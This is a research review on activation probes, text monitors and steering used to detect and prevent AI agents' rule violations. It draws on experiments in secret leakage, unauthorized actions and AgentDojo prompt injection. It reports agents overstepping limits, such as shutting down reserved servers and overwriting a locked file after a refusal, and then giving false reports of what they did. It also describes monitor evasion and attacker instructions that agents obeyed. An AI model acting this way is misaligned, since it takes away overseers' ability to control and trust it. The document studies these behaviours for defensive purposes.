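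The probe reads the residual stream at the last token of a call's input. Raghav scored the calls from when the target first read the string up to and including its first leak. Including earlier calls would have credited the probe with detecting that the target had opened the file. Raghav left out later calls because the string is already in the conversation after a leak.

### Comparing calls from the same round

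Leaks tended to come in early rounds, and they were more common in some scenarios than others. The share of Qwen's episodes with a leak ranged from 33% to 51% across the six scenarios. A detector given only the round and the scenario would therefore score above chance without using the text of the conversation. Suppose one call in round 2 leaks, while another call in round 2 and three calls in round 10 are harmless. A rule that rates early rounds as riskier gives the leaking call the same score as the other round 2 call and a higher score than the three in round 10, so its AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875.

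To prevent this, Raghav compared each leaking call only with harmless calls from the same scenario and round, and then took a weighted average:

AUROC = sum over groups of (leaks in the group / leaks in all groups) × AUROC within the group

Each group is one round of one scenario. The rule in the example now gets exactly 0.5, because it gives both calls in round 2 the same score. Excluding groups without both kinds of call left 457 of the 1,825 calls in the Qwen test episodes, including all 38 leaks.

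The correction can change whether a detector appears to work. Jev, a commercial model that reads text and returns the probability that the answer to a question is yes, had an AUROC of 0.86 on the study's second target model when all calls were pooled. Within groups, its AUROC was 0.40, worse than guessing. Its scores rose with the pressure on the target, which doesn't help to tell calls in a group apart because they all come from episodes under that pressure.

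Calls in the same group still differ, because peers word their requests differently and one target may have just reopened the file while another has not. A probe can use these differences, and they are important for explaining what this one reads.

### A warning just before the leak

On new Qwen episodes not used in training, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 for the call that leaks. Raghav set the alarm threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in development episodes where the peer never asked for the string. At that threshold, it caught 31 of the 38 leaking calls (82%) and flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the target refused throughout. Jev, which had no training on these labels, caught 26% at a similar false alarm rate.

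The test episodes came from scenarios that also appeared in the probe's training data. The development results are a stricter test of generalization to new scenarios, because the probe was trained on five scenarios and tested on the sixth. Its AUROC was still 0.96. But all six scenarios share one task template, so neither figure shows how well the probe would work on a different kind of task.

Raghav then trained separate probes to predict leaks further ahead. The table shows their AUROCs on development episodes for Qwen and GPT-OSS 20B, the open OpenAI model from the experiments on early answers.

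| What the probe predicts | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| This call leaks | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| The next call leaks | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| The target leaks in this round or the next | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| The target leaks at some point in the episode | 0.53 | 0.61 |

For Qwen, the last figure is statistically indistinguishable from chance. If the target had formed a lasting intention to give in and the probe could read it, calls from several rounds before the leak should have stood out. Perhaps the target had not yet formed such an intention, or had formed one that a linear probe at the last token cannot read. Episodes that Raghav reran from the same state often ended differently, which suggests that the outcome was often not yet settled.

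That isn't evidence against an initial condition, because the target picks its words partly at random and the peer sends new messages in every round. The useful signal may form only just before the act, as in the monkeys' hurried reaches.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested how well an agent's uncertainty predicts failure in long research tasks. Across five models and three benchmarks, the uncertainty signals predicted failure poorly until the agent had completed 80 to 90% of its run, and then improved sharply. Agents often switched to a new line of search, so their uncertainty about the old one did little to predict the result.

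GPT-OSS 20B refused plain requests for the secret string, so Raghav gave it a peer that first discusses the ordinary task and then asks for a copy of the whole configuration block in a shared file, without mentioning the secret inside it. The model leaked the secret in 146 of 238 development episodes, nearly always by copying the block. It may have done so as much through carelessness as by giving in. The probe's weaker warning one call earlier also has a simple explanation, since the model usually reopened the file just before it leaked. A detector that only checked whether the model had reopened the file did about as well as the probe.

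For this model, Raghav also built a probe that scores every token of the written reasoning and keeps the highest score. Raghav fixed the probe's weights and threshold before collecting the test episodes. On those episodes, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.91, caught 14 of 26 leaking calls and flagged 2.4% of the calls in refusing episodes. The AUROC estimate is rough because there were so few leaks, and its 95% interval runs from 0.78 to 0.99. The simpler probe at the end of the prompt fell to an AUROC of 0.82 on the test episodes and caught only 8 of the 26 leaking calls.

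### How much the text gives away

Jev had no labelled examples, so its poor results do not show that the conversation lacks the information. To test whether it does, Raghav trained a classifier on the same calls as the probe but gave it only word counts, with the secret masked. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.93 on Qwen's development episodes, against 0.96 for the probe. It reached 0.96 on the test episodes, against 0.98 for the probe, a gap small enough to be noise. On GPT-OSS 20B's development episodes, the classifier reached 0.86 and the probe 0.91. Most of the probe's lead over Jev therefore came from training on labelled leaks, and reading activations added little.

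The Qwen classifier did best when it was given only the latest message in the conversation. With the full conversation, its AUROC dropped to 0.71. The latest message is often the content of the protected file, which the target has just opened, and a rule that checks only for this has an AUROC of 0.83. The probe must use something more, because it still ranked leaks above harmless calls, with an AUROC of 0.85, among calls that directly follow such a read. It also doesn't depend on the target having already promised to share the string, since its test AUROC was 0.97 without the calls that followed such a promise.

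The model may still make an internal decision despite the near-tie. The activation at the end of a prompt depends only on the prompt, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could in principle recover anything the probe reads. If a certain kind of message reliably persuades the target, word counts will predict the leak whether or not the target represents its choice.

The performance of word-count classifiers also depends on the test. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a similar classifier did significantly worse than a probe when both were trained on artificial data and tested on other datasets. Tsatsos found that probes for harmful requests clearly beat word-based classifiers on prompts written to defeat keyword matching, but lost much of that lead on an independent set. Raghav's shared template probably helps a word-count classifier, since the same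 phrases and file names recur.

### When sharing is allowed

To test whether the probe distinguishes forbidden disclosures from permitted ones, Raghav replayed the leaking calls from the test episodes with a rule that let the target share the string with teammates, leaving the rest of each conversation unchanged. The median change in the probe's score was 0.00 for both models. With Qwen, 31 of the 38 calls crossed the threshold under the original rule, and 32 did under the new one.

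A probe that read a decision to break the rule should have given lower scores once there was no rule to break. But the replayed conversations still contained the target's earlier refusals, which implied that the string was secret. The replay also kept the target's original replies, so it does not show what the target would have done if it had been allowed to reveal the string.

In new episodes, Qwen no longer refused. In one scenario, where it had permission to share the string and no warning about consequences, it did so in all 29 episodes, always in the first or second round. The probe flagged only 8 of these disclosures. Taken alone, this would suggest that the probe can distinguish permitted sharing from a leak after all.

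More episodes, covering five scenarios, suggested another explanation. The table shows how many disclosures the probe flagged when the target had just read the string and when it had not. The second row includes the 29 episodes above.

| Rule and request | Flagged right after a read | Flagged at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing forbidden | 45 of 46 | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Sharing allowed, peer asks at once | 35 of 36 | 24 of 73 (33%) |
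| Sharing allowed, peer asks in its fifth message | 91 of 91 | 1 of 7 (14%) |

Right after a read, the probe flagged almost every disclosure, allowed or not. At other times it flagged forbidden disclosures about twice as often as allowed ones. The difference between the first two rows is 28 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 49. The target never refused or hedged when sharing was allowed, but it had done so before 51 of the 77 forbidden leaks, so the probe may be responding to the argument before the disclosure rather than to the rule.

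### Decision, initial condition or risky situation

These results bear on three accounts of what the probe reads. The state it reads may represent a decision to disclose the string, or it may only be an initial condition for writing it. Or the probe may detect a risky situation, such as a secret the agent has just read and an insistent colleague, from activity that doesn't help produce the leak. Raghav cites Fomin and colleagues, who warn that probes on agents may read the situation rather than the action.

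| Result | Decision to disclose | Initial condition | Risky situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts predict leaks nearly as well | Possible, if certain messages reliably persuade the target | Possible, if certain messages reliably produce the state | Expected |
| Permission leaves replayed scores unchanged | Expected, if the target would still disclose | Expected, if the rule does not alter the state | Expected, because the conversation is the same |
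| The probe flags allowed disclosures right after a read | Expected | Expected | Expected, because the secret is fresh |
| At other times it flags allowed disclosures less often | Unexpected, unless the probe reads the decision only in part | Possible, if calm and contested disclosures start from different states | Expected, because nobody is pressing the target |

The results count most clearly against the explanation that the probe detects a decision to break the rule, since it also flagged disclosures that broke no rule. The explanation that it detects a risky situation fits every row with the fewest added assumptions, but partly because "situation" is vague and can include anything in the prompt. A description of the situation detailed enough to predict which call leaks also describes the circumstances that would lead a model to decide to leak.

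Raghav leaves the question open because all of this evidence is correlational and no episode combined permission with pressure. If a peer had to argue for a string that the target was free to share, high scores would point to pressure and low scores to permission. The late requests were meant to separate timing from permission, but the target reopened the file before 91 of its 98 disclosures, which left seven useful cases.

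Accidental leaks provide another way to check whether a probe detects decisions or risky situations. An automated judge classified 16 of Qwen's 66 development leaks as accidental, for example because the target quoted the string while refusing to share it. A probe for decisions should miss accidental leaks more often than deliberate ones, while a probe for risky situations should catch both about equally often.

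Only an edit could show whether the target uses the state. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) ran such a test in a simpler setting in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*. They asked models factual questions and objected when the answers were correct. Like Raghav, they read activations at the end of the prompt and compared matched cases, in this case ones where a model gave in and ones where it held firm on the same question. In Qwen2.5-7B, the resulting direction predicted giving in with an AUROC of 0.78. Ablating it in every layer reduced the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones from 17.8% to 13.0%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction had an AUROC of 0.71, but ablating it had no detectable effect.

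If an edit changed what the secret-sharing agent did, that would be evidence against the explanation that the probe only detects a risky situation, but it would not show whether the probe reads a decision or an initial condition. If the edit failed, it might only have targeted the wrong layer. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found layers of Qwen2.5-7B where they could decode whether the model was treating a command as an instruction or as data, but where edits along that direction never changed its choice of tool. Such edits a few layers later changed 82 to 98% of choices. Raghav's probe for GPT-OSS 20B reads fairly early layers, so an edit there would need a follow-up in later layers.

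### Using the probe without knowing what it reads

An overseer can act on the alarms before anyone settles the question. Raghav suggests holding each flagged call for a reviewer that has information the probe lacks, such as a person, a stronger model or a program that checks the drafted reply before it goes out. Adding a second detector that reads the same input did not help. With interruptions limited to at most one in twenty refusing episodes, the probe alone caught 10 of 38 leaking episodes, and the best combination with a text-based detector caught 9.

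For the leaks in this experiment, a filter that searches outgoing text for the exact string would do better than any of these detectors. The probe would be more useful against an agent that rewords or encodes the secret, but Raghav did not test that case. If an overseer has no access to the model's weights, the trained word classifier is a reasonable substitute for the probe, at least for conversations as uniform as these.

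The reviewer would have many false alarms to check. In Qwen's test episodes with a persistent peer, the probe flagged 129 calls, of which 31 (24%) were leaks. It raised at least one alarm in 30 of the 51 episodes (59%) where the target refused throughout, because a small error rate per call adds up over a median of 23 calls. It also raised an alarm in 12 of 19 episodes where the peer never asked for the secret.

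Sharing was forbidden in all of those episodes, so every false alarm fell on a call that disclosed nothing. The probe also doesn't distinguish permitted disclosures from leaks, which would add false alarms where sharing is allowed. When sharing was allowed and the peer asked at once, the probe flagged 59 of 109 disclosures. If the test episodes had contained as many permitted disclosures as leaks, and the probe had flagged them at that rate, the share of its alarms that were real leaks would have fallen from 24% to about 21%. In a workplace where agents pass credentials to each other all day, permitted disclosures would far outnumber leaks, and most alarms could end up interrupting legitimate work.

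Better training data might reduce this problem. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026), for instance, includes authorized cases of the same action among its harmless examples. For the secret-sharing agent, some of those examples would have to be disclosures that the target was free to make but agreed to only after an argument. Otherwise a new probe could learn to detect the argument instead of whether the disclosure was permitted.

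## Agents that act without authorization

Raghav's probe could not reliably distinguish a forbidden disclosure from a permitted one. Fayyazi and colleagues trained probes to make that distinction, using agents that sometimes take an action just after learning that they are not allowed to. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra over similar behaviour, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI's head of safety systems, whom Fayyazi and colleagues quote, said the model fell short in staying within its authorization and in how it reported back to users.

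### Tasks that differ in one fact

Fayyazi and colleagues wrote 24 task templates on subjects such as cloud costs, access rights and backups. Each task has two versions with the same tools and random seed, which differ only in a single fact, such as a line of policy or a message from a file's owner. This fact forbids a critical action in one version and allows it in the other, the authorized twin. The tools are simulated and do not enforce the rules, so a forbidden action succeeds if the agent tries it.

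In one task, the finance department wants the monthly cloud bill cut from $8,240 to below $5,000. Shutting down one group of servers would save $3,400, but another team has reserved them and their record is marked "stop allowed: no". One of the four models in the study, Muse-Glimmer-30B (Muse for short), noted in its reasoning that it needed permission, then shut the servers down anyway. Four steps later, it asked for permission as if they were still running. The owner refused, and Muse reported that it could not reduce the bill because of the refusal.

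The other three models were Google's Gemma-4, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and GPT-OSS 20B. After reading the deciding fact, Gemma-4 took the forbidden action in 13% of episodes, GPT-OSS in 5%, Muse in 3% and Qwen3.8 in 2%. Across 1,081 violations by three of the models, the agent's final report was false in 70% of cases with a late request for permission and in 8% of the others.

To train a probe for violations, the researchers needed harmless examples for comparison. If these were all other types of action, such as reading files and sending messages, a probe could succeed just by recognizing the type of action. On the cloud task, a probe that gave every shutdown a high score and everything else a low one would then have an AUROC of 1, but it would also flag every authorized shutdown.

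Fayyazi and colleagues therefore included the authorized twin's version of the same critical action among the harmless examples. A probe that detects only shutdowns gives the forbidden and the authorized shutdown the same score, so its AUROC for that comparison is 0.5. If half the harmless examples are authorized shutdowns, its overall AUROC falls to 0.75. To do better, a probe has to use information that depends on whether the shutdown is authorized.

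*Same Action, Different Justification* (2026) used similar pairs to test language models as judges of an agent's actions. When the judges received only the tool, its target and its parameters, they failed on almost all pairs in which the answer depended on how far someone's delegated authority extended.

The probe also cannot succeed by detecting the prohibition alone, because the other harmless examples in the test came from agents that obeyed the same prohibition. It needs information about both the action and the rule, but this does not show that the network has a single state for "I am about to do something forbidden". Let a be 1 for the critical action and 0 for any other, and let f be 1 if the rule forbids the critical action and 0 if it allows it. The sum a + f is 2 for a violation and at most 1 for every harmless example. A linear probe can compute this sum even if the network never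 combines the two signals.

### When the violation becomes predictable

Until the agent reads the deciding fact, the two versions of a task are identical, so no monitor can tell them apart. Measured AUROCs for violations committed before that point were between 0.48 and 0.51. This kind of monitor therefore cannot detect violations by an agent that never looks up the rule, unless another component fetches the fact.

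Once the agent had read the fact, the researchers compared the probe with two monitors that read text. One was a classifier trained on word frequencies, and the other was a language model with no special training that read the history and the agent's reasoning. The table gives AUROCs on new episodes from all four models. The researchers ran the language model monitor on only a subset of the cases.

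| Moment | Probe | Trained text classifier | Language-model monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the deciding fact | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Two actions before the violation | 0.66 | 0.71 | not given |
| One action before the violation | 0.76 | 0.78 | not given |
| At the decision, all harmless actions | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| At the decision, other actions only | 0.985 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| At the decision, authorized twin only | 0.92 | 0.945 | 0.95 |

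The first forecast is better than chance but of little practical use. The AUROC was only 0.73 even when the violation was the agent's next action. As in Raghav's experiment, activity well before the act gave little warning.

"At the decision" means the point after the agent has written its reasoning for a turn and before it writes the tool call. Fayyazi and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that the probe would flag 10% of authorized critical actions in the development data. On new episodes, the probe flagged between 84% and 98% of violations, depending on the model, and between 7% and 14% of authorized critical actions.

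By then the agent has usually written down its plan, so a text monitor can read it too. Both text monitors were better than the probe at separating a violation from the authorized version of the same action, where the permission appears in the text. The probe was better at separating violations from other kinds of action. When violations were compared with all harmless actions, the language model was slightly ahead of the probe, and the probe's small lead over the trained classifier could be noise.

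The researchers told some agents that a monitor flags any reasoning about permissions and instructed them to keep to technical steps. Even under these instructions, a language model monitoring the agents' text caught 96% of violating turns, compared with 85% for the probe. The probe was better at predicting false reports under the same instructions, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.65 for the language model. For detecting violations as they happen, the probe's main advantage is speed, because it adds a few microseconds of computation where the language model took 33 seconds.

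### One steered turn

The researchers then tried to prevent violations by steering. To find a direction, they took a single state of an episode and let the agent continue from it several times. Some continuations led to a violation and others did not. For each state they computed

d = average activation in continuations without a violation - average activation in continuations with one

and averaged d over many states.

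Comparing continuations of the same state removes differences unrelated to the choice. Suppose one entry of the activation is 10 in cloud-cost tasks and 0 in all others, and cloud-cost tasks make up 80% of the violating turns but only 20% of the rest. Across all episodes, the entry averages 8 for violating turns and 2 for the others, a difference of 6 that reflects only the subject of the tasks. Among continuations of a single cloud-cost state, the entry is 10 in both groups, so the difference is zero.

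The same state could lead to either outcome, as when Raghav reran episodes. The direction therefore describes how the continuations diverge and need not match anything a probe could read beforehand.

The researchers compared this kind of direction with the one that best predicted a false report. On Muse, steering along a direction built from honest and dishonest continuations reduced the share of false reports from 71% to 44%. Steering along the predictive direction did not reduce it at any strength. The two directions were almost exactly perpendicular. So were two versions of the predictor trained on different halves of the data, which suggests that many unrelated directions can predict a false report. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* argues instead that features that predict a behaviour are the more natural ones to steer. The two papers report steering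 different behaviours, so both could be right about their own cases.

For the main test, Fayyazi and colleagues returned about 200 episodes per model to the point just before a violation and let the agent write that turn again. Gemma-4 repeated the violation in 41% of cases without steering, and in 5.5% when the researchers steered only the turns that the probe flagged. This gated steering prevented 71 violations and caused none.

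Steering every rewritten turn, whether or not the probe flagged it, blocked much legitimate work. In the authorized twin, the share of turns in which the agent did the permitted work or referred the matter to someone fell from 89% to 58.5% for Gemma-4 and from 84% to 35% for Qwen3.8. It fell only slightly for Muse and GPT-OSS. With the gate, the share was 81.5% for Gemma-4 and 80% for Qwen3.8. This loss of legitimate work appears only in episodes where the agent is allowed to act, so constant steering would have looked successful without the authorized twins.

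### Following the agent for longer

Results from a single turn can also overstate the benefit of steering. When the agents continued for six more turns without further steering, Gemma-4 went on to commit 70% of the violations that steering had initially prevented. By the end, it had committed the violation in 57.5% of the episodes, compared with 65.5% without steering. Muse and Qwen3.8 later committed about 60% of the prevented violations, but GPT-OSS committed only 16%.

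Checking every action worked much better. Whenever the probe flagged a proposed tool call, the researchers discarded the turn and had the agent write it again under steering. Over whole episodes, this reduced Gemma-4's violation rate from 68% to 15%. But repeated false alarms lowered the share of authorized tasks that Gemma-4 completed from 100% to 94%.

A third policy steers the agent at the first alarm and sends every later flagged action to an approver before it runs. Under this policy, Gemma-4's violations fell from 70% to 9%, and it completed all of its authorized tasks. In the table comparing the three policies, the first column covers a single turn and the other two cover whole episodes.

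| Model | One gated turn | Every action gated | Steer once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 41% to 5.5% | 68% to 15% | 70% to 9% |
| Qwen3.8 | 27% to 4% | 41% to 5% | 41% to 7% |
| Muse | 17.5% to 9.5% | 38% to 17% | 35% to 20% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 68.5% to 51% | 77% to 63% | 78% to 60% |

The approver in these tests was part of the simulation and applied the correct permission rule, so some of the gain came from information that neither the probe nor the steering supplied. It rejected 29 of the 51 requests it received in Gemma-4's unauthorized episodes. A language model that saw only the transcript was a weaker substitute. It blocked permitted work when told to refuse unclear cases, but preserved the gain when it could pass them to a person, which it did for about a quarter of the requests. The researchers tested this on recorded requests, not in live episodes.

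The poor results on GPT-OSS probably come more from the steering than from the probe, because violations were still common after a steered turn. The third policy also runs the steered turn without checking it again, so the approver never sees any forbidden action that remains in it. About half of the GPT-OSS agents violated in the first gated turn, so most of the remaining 60% may come from that turn. Asking the approver at the first alarm could work better for a model that responds poorly to steering.

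### When the agent believes a forged instruction

Fayyazi and colleagues concluded that their probe reads the agent's belief that an action is unauthorized, partly because it missed most of the actions that agents took for the attacker in the standard attack of the AgentDojo benchmark. AgentDojo hides attackers' instructions in the emails, web pages and other data that an agent's tools return, and in the standard attack the hidden instruction claims to come from the user. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 10% of ordinary actions, the probe flagged only 7% of the actions that GPT-OSS took for the attacker. It flagged 9% for Gemma-4, which the researchers had warned not to obey instructions in tool results.

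The agents' written reasoning suggests why. GPT-OSS mentioned a reason for doubt before only 2% of these actions. It treated the forged instruction as the user's own request, so it did not treat the action as a violation. Attacker-directed actions tended to score lower than ordinary uses of the same tool, with AUROCs of 0.28 for GPT-OSS and 0.23 for Gemma-4, though the Gemma-4 result was not statistically significant.

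Other research supports this explanation. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models often represent injected text as if the user had written it. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when this confusion was weakest and 70% of the time when it was strongest. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared several internal signals on successful and failed attacks. A probe trained to recognize injected instructions in Qwen3.6 had an AUROC of 0.90 for failed attacks but only 0.64 for successful ones. Such a monitor can perform well on average while missing successful attacks.

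But AgentDojo's unfamiliar tools and prompts could have disrupted the probe without any change in belief, if the probe had learned some incidental feature of the training tasks. The researchers removed each of the eight kinds of safety rule from the training data in turn. The probe still separated violations of the missing kind from their authorized twins with an average AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.90 when it had trained on all of them. This supports the belief account, because the tasks differ while the belief that something is forbidden stays the same. For rules about budgets and service limits, though, the AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64. Perhaps models represent exceeding a limit differently from lacking permission.

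Fayyazi and colleagues also predicted a failure. On an airline customer-service benchmark, GPT-OSS often broke the rules because it had never checked them. A probe that reads a belief should miss such violations. Gating every action made no difference, with violations in 14.2% of episodes without the gate and 15.0% with it. But a probe that did not work on airline tasks would have given the same result. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers needed agents that knowingly broke the rules on this benchmark. There were hardly any, since agents took a forbidden action in only 1 of the 95 cases where the system had shown them it was forbidden.

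GPT-OSS is a difficult case for the belief account even on the original tasks. A separate probe decoded the deciding fact from activations at the moment of violation in 94% of cases for Muse but only 3% for GPT-OSS, although the violation probe worked on both. GPT-OSS may represent the fact in a form that the separate probe missed, or the violation probe may use something else in this model.

Retraining the probe on 29 AgentDojo tasks made it useful again. The researchers labelled actions that followed an injected instruction as positive and all others as negative, including actions agents took after seeing and ignoring an injection. At a false-alarm rate of 10% on ordinary actions, the new probe flagged 88% of attacker-directed actions for Gemma-4 and 89% for GPT-OSS. On 68 new tasks, gating every action, with the original steering direction, reduced the attack success rate from 11.7% to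 5.7% for Gemma-4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% for GPT-OSS. Neither model completed measurably less ordinary work.

The retrained probe uses the same method but cannot be reading the same belief, because these agents think their actions are allowed. It may have learned how models respond to text made to look like a message from the user. All the attacks had that form, so the results don't show how well the probe would work on a forged approval from a manager or an altered entry in a permissions database.

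A belief about permission is also different from an intended action. An agent that wrongly believes it has permission can intend a harmful action without this monitor detecting anything. An AUROC of 0.94 gives developers no reason to test the probe on forged approvals and outdated records, but knowing that it reads a belief does. Defenders of prediction can reply that testing on AgentDojo exposed the problem anyway, and that the researchers corrected it without having to prove what the probe reads.

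### Why prevented violations return

Fayyazi and colleagues give two explanations for why the violations return. They write that "the intent outlives the steered turn", which suggests that an internal state persists, and that the surrounding text still supports the violation. This return resembles the restoration of b in the worked example, but it could also happen if the agent reread the conversation and formed the same plan again.

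For a transformer, these explanations are hard to separate. Without steering, the weights and the text so far determine every activation, so a plan can't exist independently of the text. But the plan could still be stored. The model might have formed it while reading an earlier part of the conversation and looked it up there in later turns, as Gemma-3-27B looked up its rhyme at the line break. Or the model might work out the violation again each turn from the finance department's demand and the available tools. Steering affects only the new turn, so both remain possible.

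Experiments on written reasoning show that a model can readily re-form a plan after part of it is removed. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied models that decide to blackmail someone in a simulated company. They removed a sentence from the model's reasoning and let the model continue from that point, repeating this until the sentence's content stopped reappearing. Remarks about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, but important planning statements persisted longer. The researchers did not edit any activations, so the earlier text was enough for the model to produce the plan again.

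The text a model writes while it is being steered can also preserve the change after steering stops. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes steering a model only at the last token of a harmful request. The model wrote "Sorry" and then refused without further steering. This suggests that a prevented violation should return less often if the steered turn contains an explicit refusal than if the agent merely does something else first. Fayyazi and colleagues do not report this comparison, but their records would allow it.

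Recent text may not explain everything. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant subjects throughout its answers. In 3.8% of the answers, the model interrupted itself, for example with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and gave a better answer despite the steering. To test whether the newly written text kept the model on topic, the researchers gave the steered model a relevant opening of the same length, which produced only about half of the improvement. Something else seems to have helped, perhaps a mechanism that compares the answer with the question. These recoveries were rare and happened under constant steering, so they may have little in common with violations that return after steering stops.

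The steering may also have left the plan untouched. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained models to track a state through a series of moves. When they edited a model's internal record of the current state, the model usually applied the next move to the edited value, in 80% of cases on one task and 91% on another. On the first task, an ordinary steering method produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, but most of its edit lay outside the part of the activation that held the record. So steering can change what a model does next without changing the record it works from. If that happened to the agents, their violations returned because the plan was still there, and no restoring process is needed to explain the return.

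Activation patching could help show whether the agent was reusing a stored plan or working it out again. Researchers could take an episode in which the violation returned and, without changing the text, replace the activations at earlier tokens with those from a similar run in which the agent obeyed the rule. If the violation stopped, later turns had probably been using something stored at those tokens. If it continued, the agent was more likely working the plan out again. The weak forecasts just after the deciding fact give some reason to expect the violation to continue, since a firm plan stored that early should have been easier to detect.

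One of Muse's episodes shows how persistent an agent can be without steering. Its task was to repair failing software without changing the tests, but the faulty file belonged to a third party and was locked. Muse asked for permission to edit the file and was refused. It tried to write to the file anyway and got an error, then created a corrected version elsewhere and copied that over the locked file. Reaching the same goal by a new route is one sign of a represented plan, but Muse could have chosen each step afresh, because the goal, the obstacles and the refusal were all in the conversation.

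## Agents that read a planted instruction

The reruns by Raghav and by Fayyazi and colleagues showed that an agent can break a rule in one run and obey it in another from the same state. A probe that reads such a state will sometimes be wrong, however well we understand its signal. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an agent's choice is still undecided when it reads an attacker's instruction. The measurement does not involve a probe, so the limit it sets applies to every kind of probe.

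The agents worked on tasks from AgentDojo, where Fayyazi and colleagues' original probe had missed most forged instructions. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds its banking tasks from 16 ordinary requests and 9 attackers' goals. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill, but the data it reads contains a hidden instruction to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The other tasks involve office software, the messaging service Slack and travel bookings.

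### Rerunning an episode from one moment

Jia and colleagues replayed the tool calls from recorded episodes up to the first step where the agent's input contained the planted instruction, and checked that the rebuilt prompt matched the original exactly. They then ran the agent from that point to the end of the episode several times, sampling new output each time and letting it act in the simulated environment. For most agents, they did eight runs from each state without written reasoning and four with it. They counted a run as compliance if the agent made a tool call that changed something and contained the attacker's account number, address or a similar detail.

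All runs from one state share the same prompt, and therefore the same activations at the end of the prompt, so they differ only in what happens afterwards. The share of runs that comply estimates the state's propensity p(s), the probability that the agent will follow the planted instruction after reaching state s. Macar and colleagues argue for similar reruns in research on written reasoning, because a single text is only one of many the model could have written.

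### The read-time share

Let y be 1 if a run complies and 0 if it does not. An outcome that is 1 with probability p has a variance of p(1 - p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is 0.5. If ȳ is the average of p(s) over all states, the variance of y over all runs is ȳ(1 - ȳ). Part of it comes from differences between states and part from differences between runs of the same state:

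between states: Var[p(s)] = average of p(s)² - ȳ²

within states: average of p(s)(1 - p(s)) = ȳ - average of p(s)²

The two parts add up to ȳ - ȳ², which is ȳ(1 - ȳ). This is the law of total variance for a yes-or-no outcome. The read-time share is the part between states as a fraction of the whole:

V = Var[p(s)] / (ȳ(1 - ȳ))

V is 1 if the agent always complies from some states and never from the others, and 0 if it is equally likely to comply from every state. Having few runs makes the states look more different than they are, and Jia and colleagues correct for this.

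Suppose there are four equally common states:

| State | p | (p - ȳ)² | p(1 - p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| D | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.156 | 0.094 |

The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so V is 0.156/0.25, or about 0.62.

A monitor that reads only the state has to give every run from state B the same score. If the score is a probability g, its average squared error over the runs from a state with propensity p is

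p(1 - p) + (g - p)²

The best possible score is g = p, which leaves an error of p(1 - p). In the example, a monitor that always answers 0.5 has an average error of 0.25, and the best possible monitor has 0.094. V, the largest fraction of the error that reading the state can remove, is therefore 62%. The limit is the same for a text classifier, a probe on a represented plan and a probe on an initial condition, because the prompt determines everything they can read before the agent samples its output.

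AUROC can hide this limit. With four runs from each state, the perfect monitor correctly ranks 60 of the 64 pairs of a complying and a resisting run, counting ties as half, for an AUROC of 0.94. But in six of the 64 pairs, both runs come from the same state, so the monitor can only tie. Jia and colleagues therefore also report a within-state AUROC, which uses only same-state pairs. Any monitor that reads only the state scores exactly 0.5 on it. This comparison removes all differences between situations, including those that remained when Raghav compared calls from the same round.

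V also depends on which states an agent encounters. If states A and D never occurred, V would fall to 0.25, even though the agent's behavior in B and C would be unchanged.

### What reasoning changes

When Qwen3-8B acted without written reasoning, its action was mostly determined by the time it had read the planted instruction. V was 0.91 across all four sets of tasks. When the model reasoned first, V fell to 0.62 (95% interval for the drop: 0.22 to 0.38).

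| Tasks | V without reasoning | V with reasoning | Compliance without reasoning | Compliance with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 0.91 | 0.66 | 60% | 38% |
| Slack | 0.79 | 0.47 | 78% | 67% |
| Office software | 0.88 | 0.46 | 8% | 6% |
| Travel | 0.90 | 0.35 | 49% | 44% |
| All four | 0.91 | 0.62 | 42% | 32% |

With reasoning, the combined V is higher than most of the separate V values because it also reflects differences between the task sets, such as the low compliance in office software.

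The model's recommended sampling settings differ between the two modes, but this did not cause the drop. In banking, V stayed at 0.90 when the model used the reasoning settings without reasoning. Longer output does not explain the drop either. Under an attack that told the agent to ignore its previous instructions, the model reasoned for about as long as under the default attack, but V fell only from 0.94 to 0.88. Jia and colleagues suggest that the default attack gives the model more to weigh because both requests seem to come from the user, but they did not test this directly.

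Other models had settled less by the time they read the instruction. In banking, V for NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B was 0.53 without reasoning and 0.30 with it. For the smaller SmolLM3-3B, V was 0.25 in both modes. Reasoning also made some models less safe, raising Nemotron's compliance in banking from 6% to 51%. These models started from states in episodes that Qwen3-8B had produced, so the figures might differ in episodes they produced themselves. Still, a developer cannot assume that a limit measured on one model holds for another.

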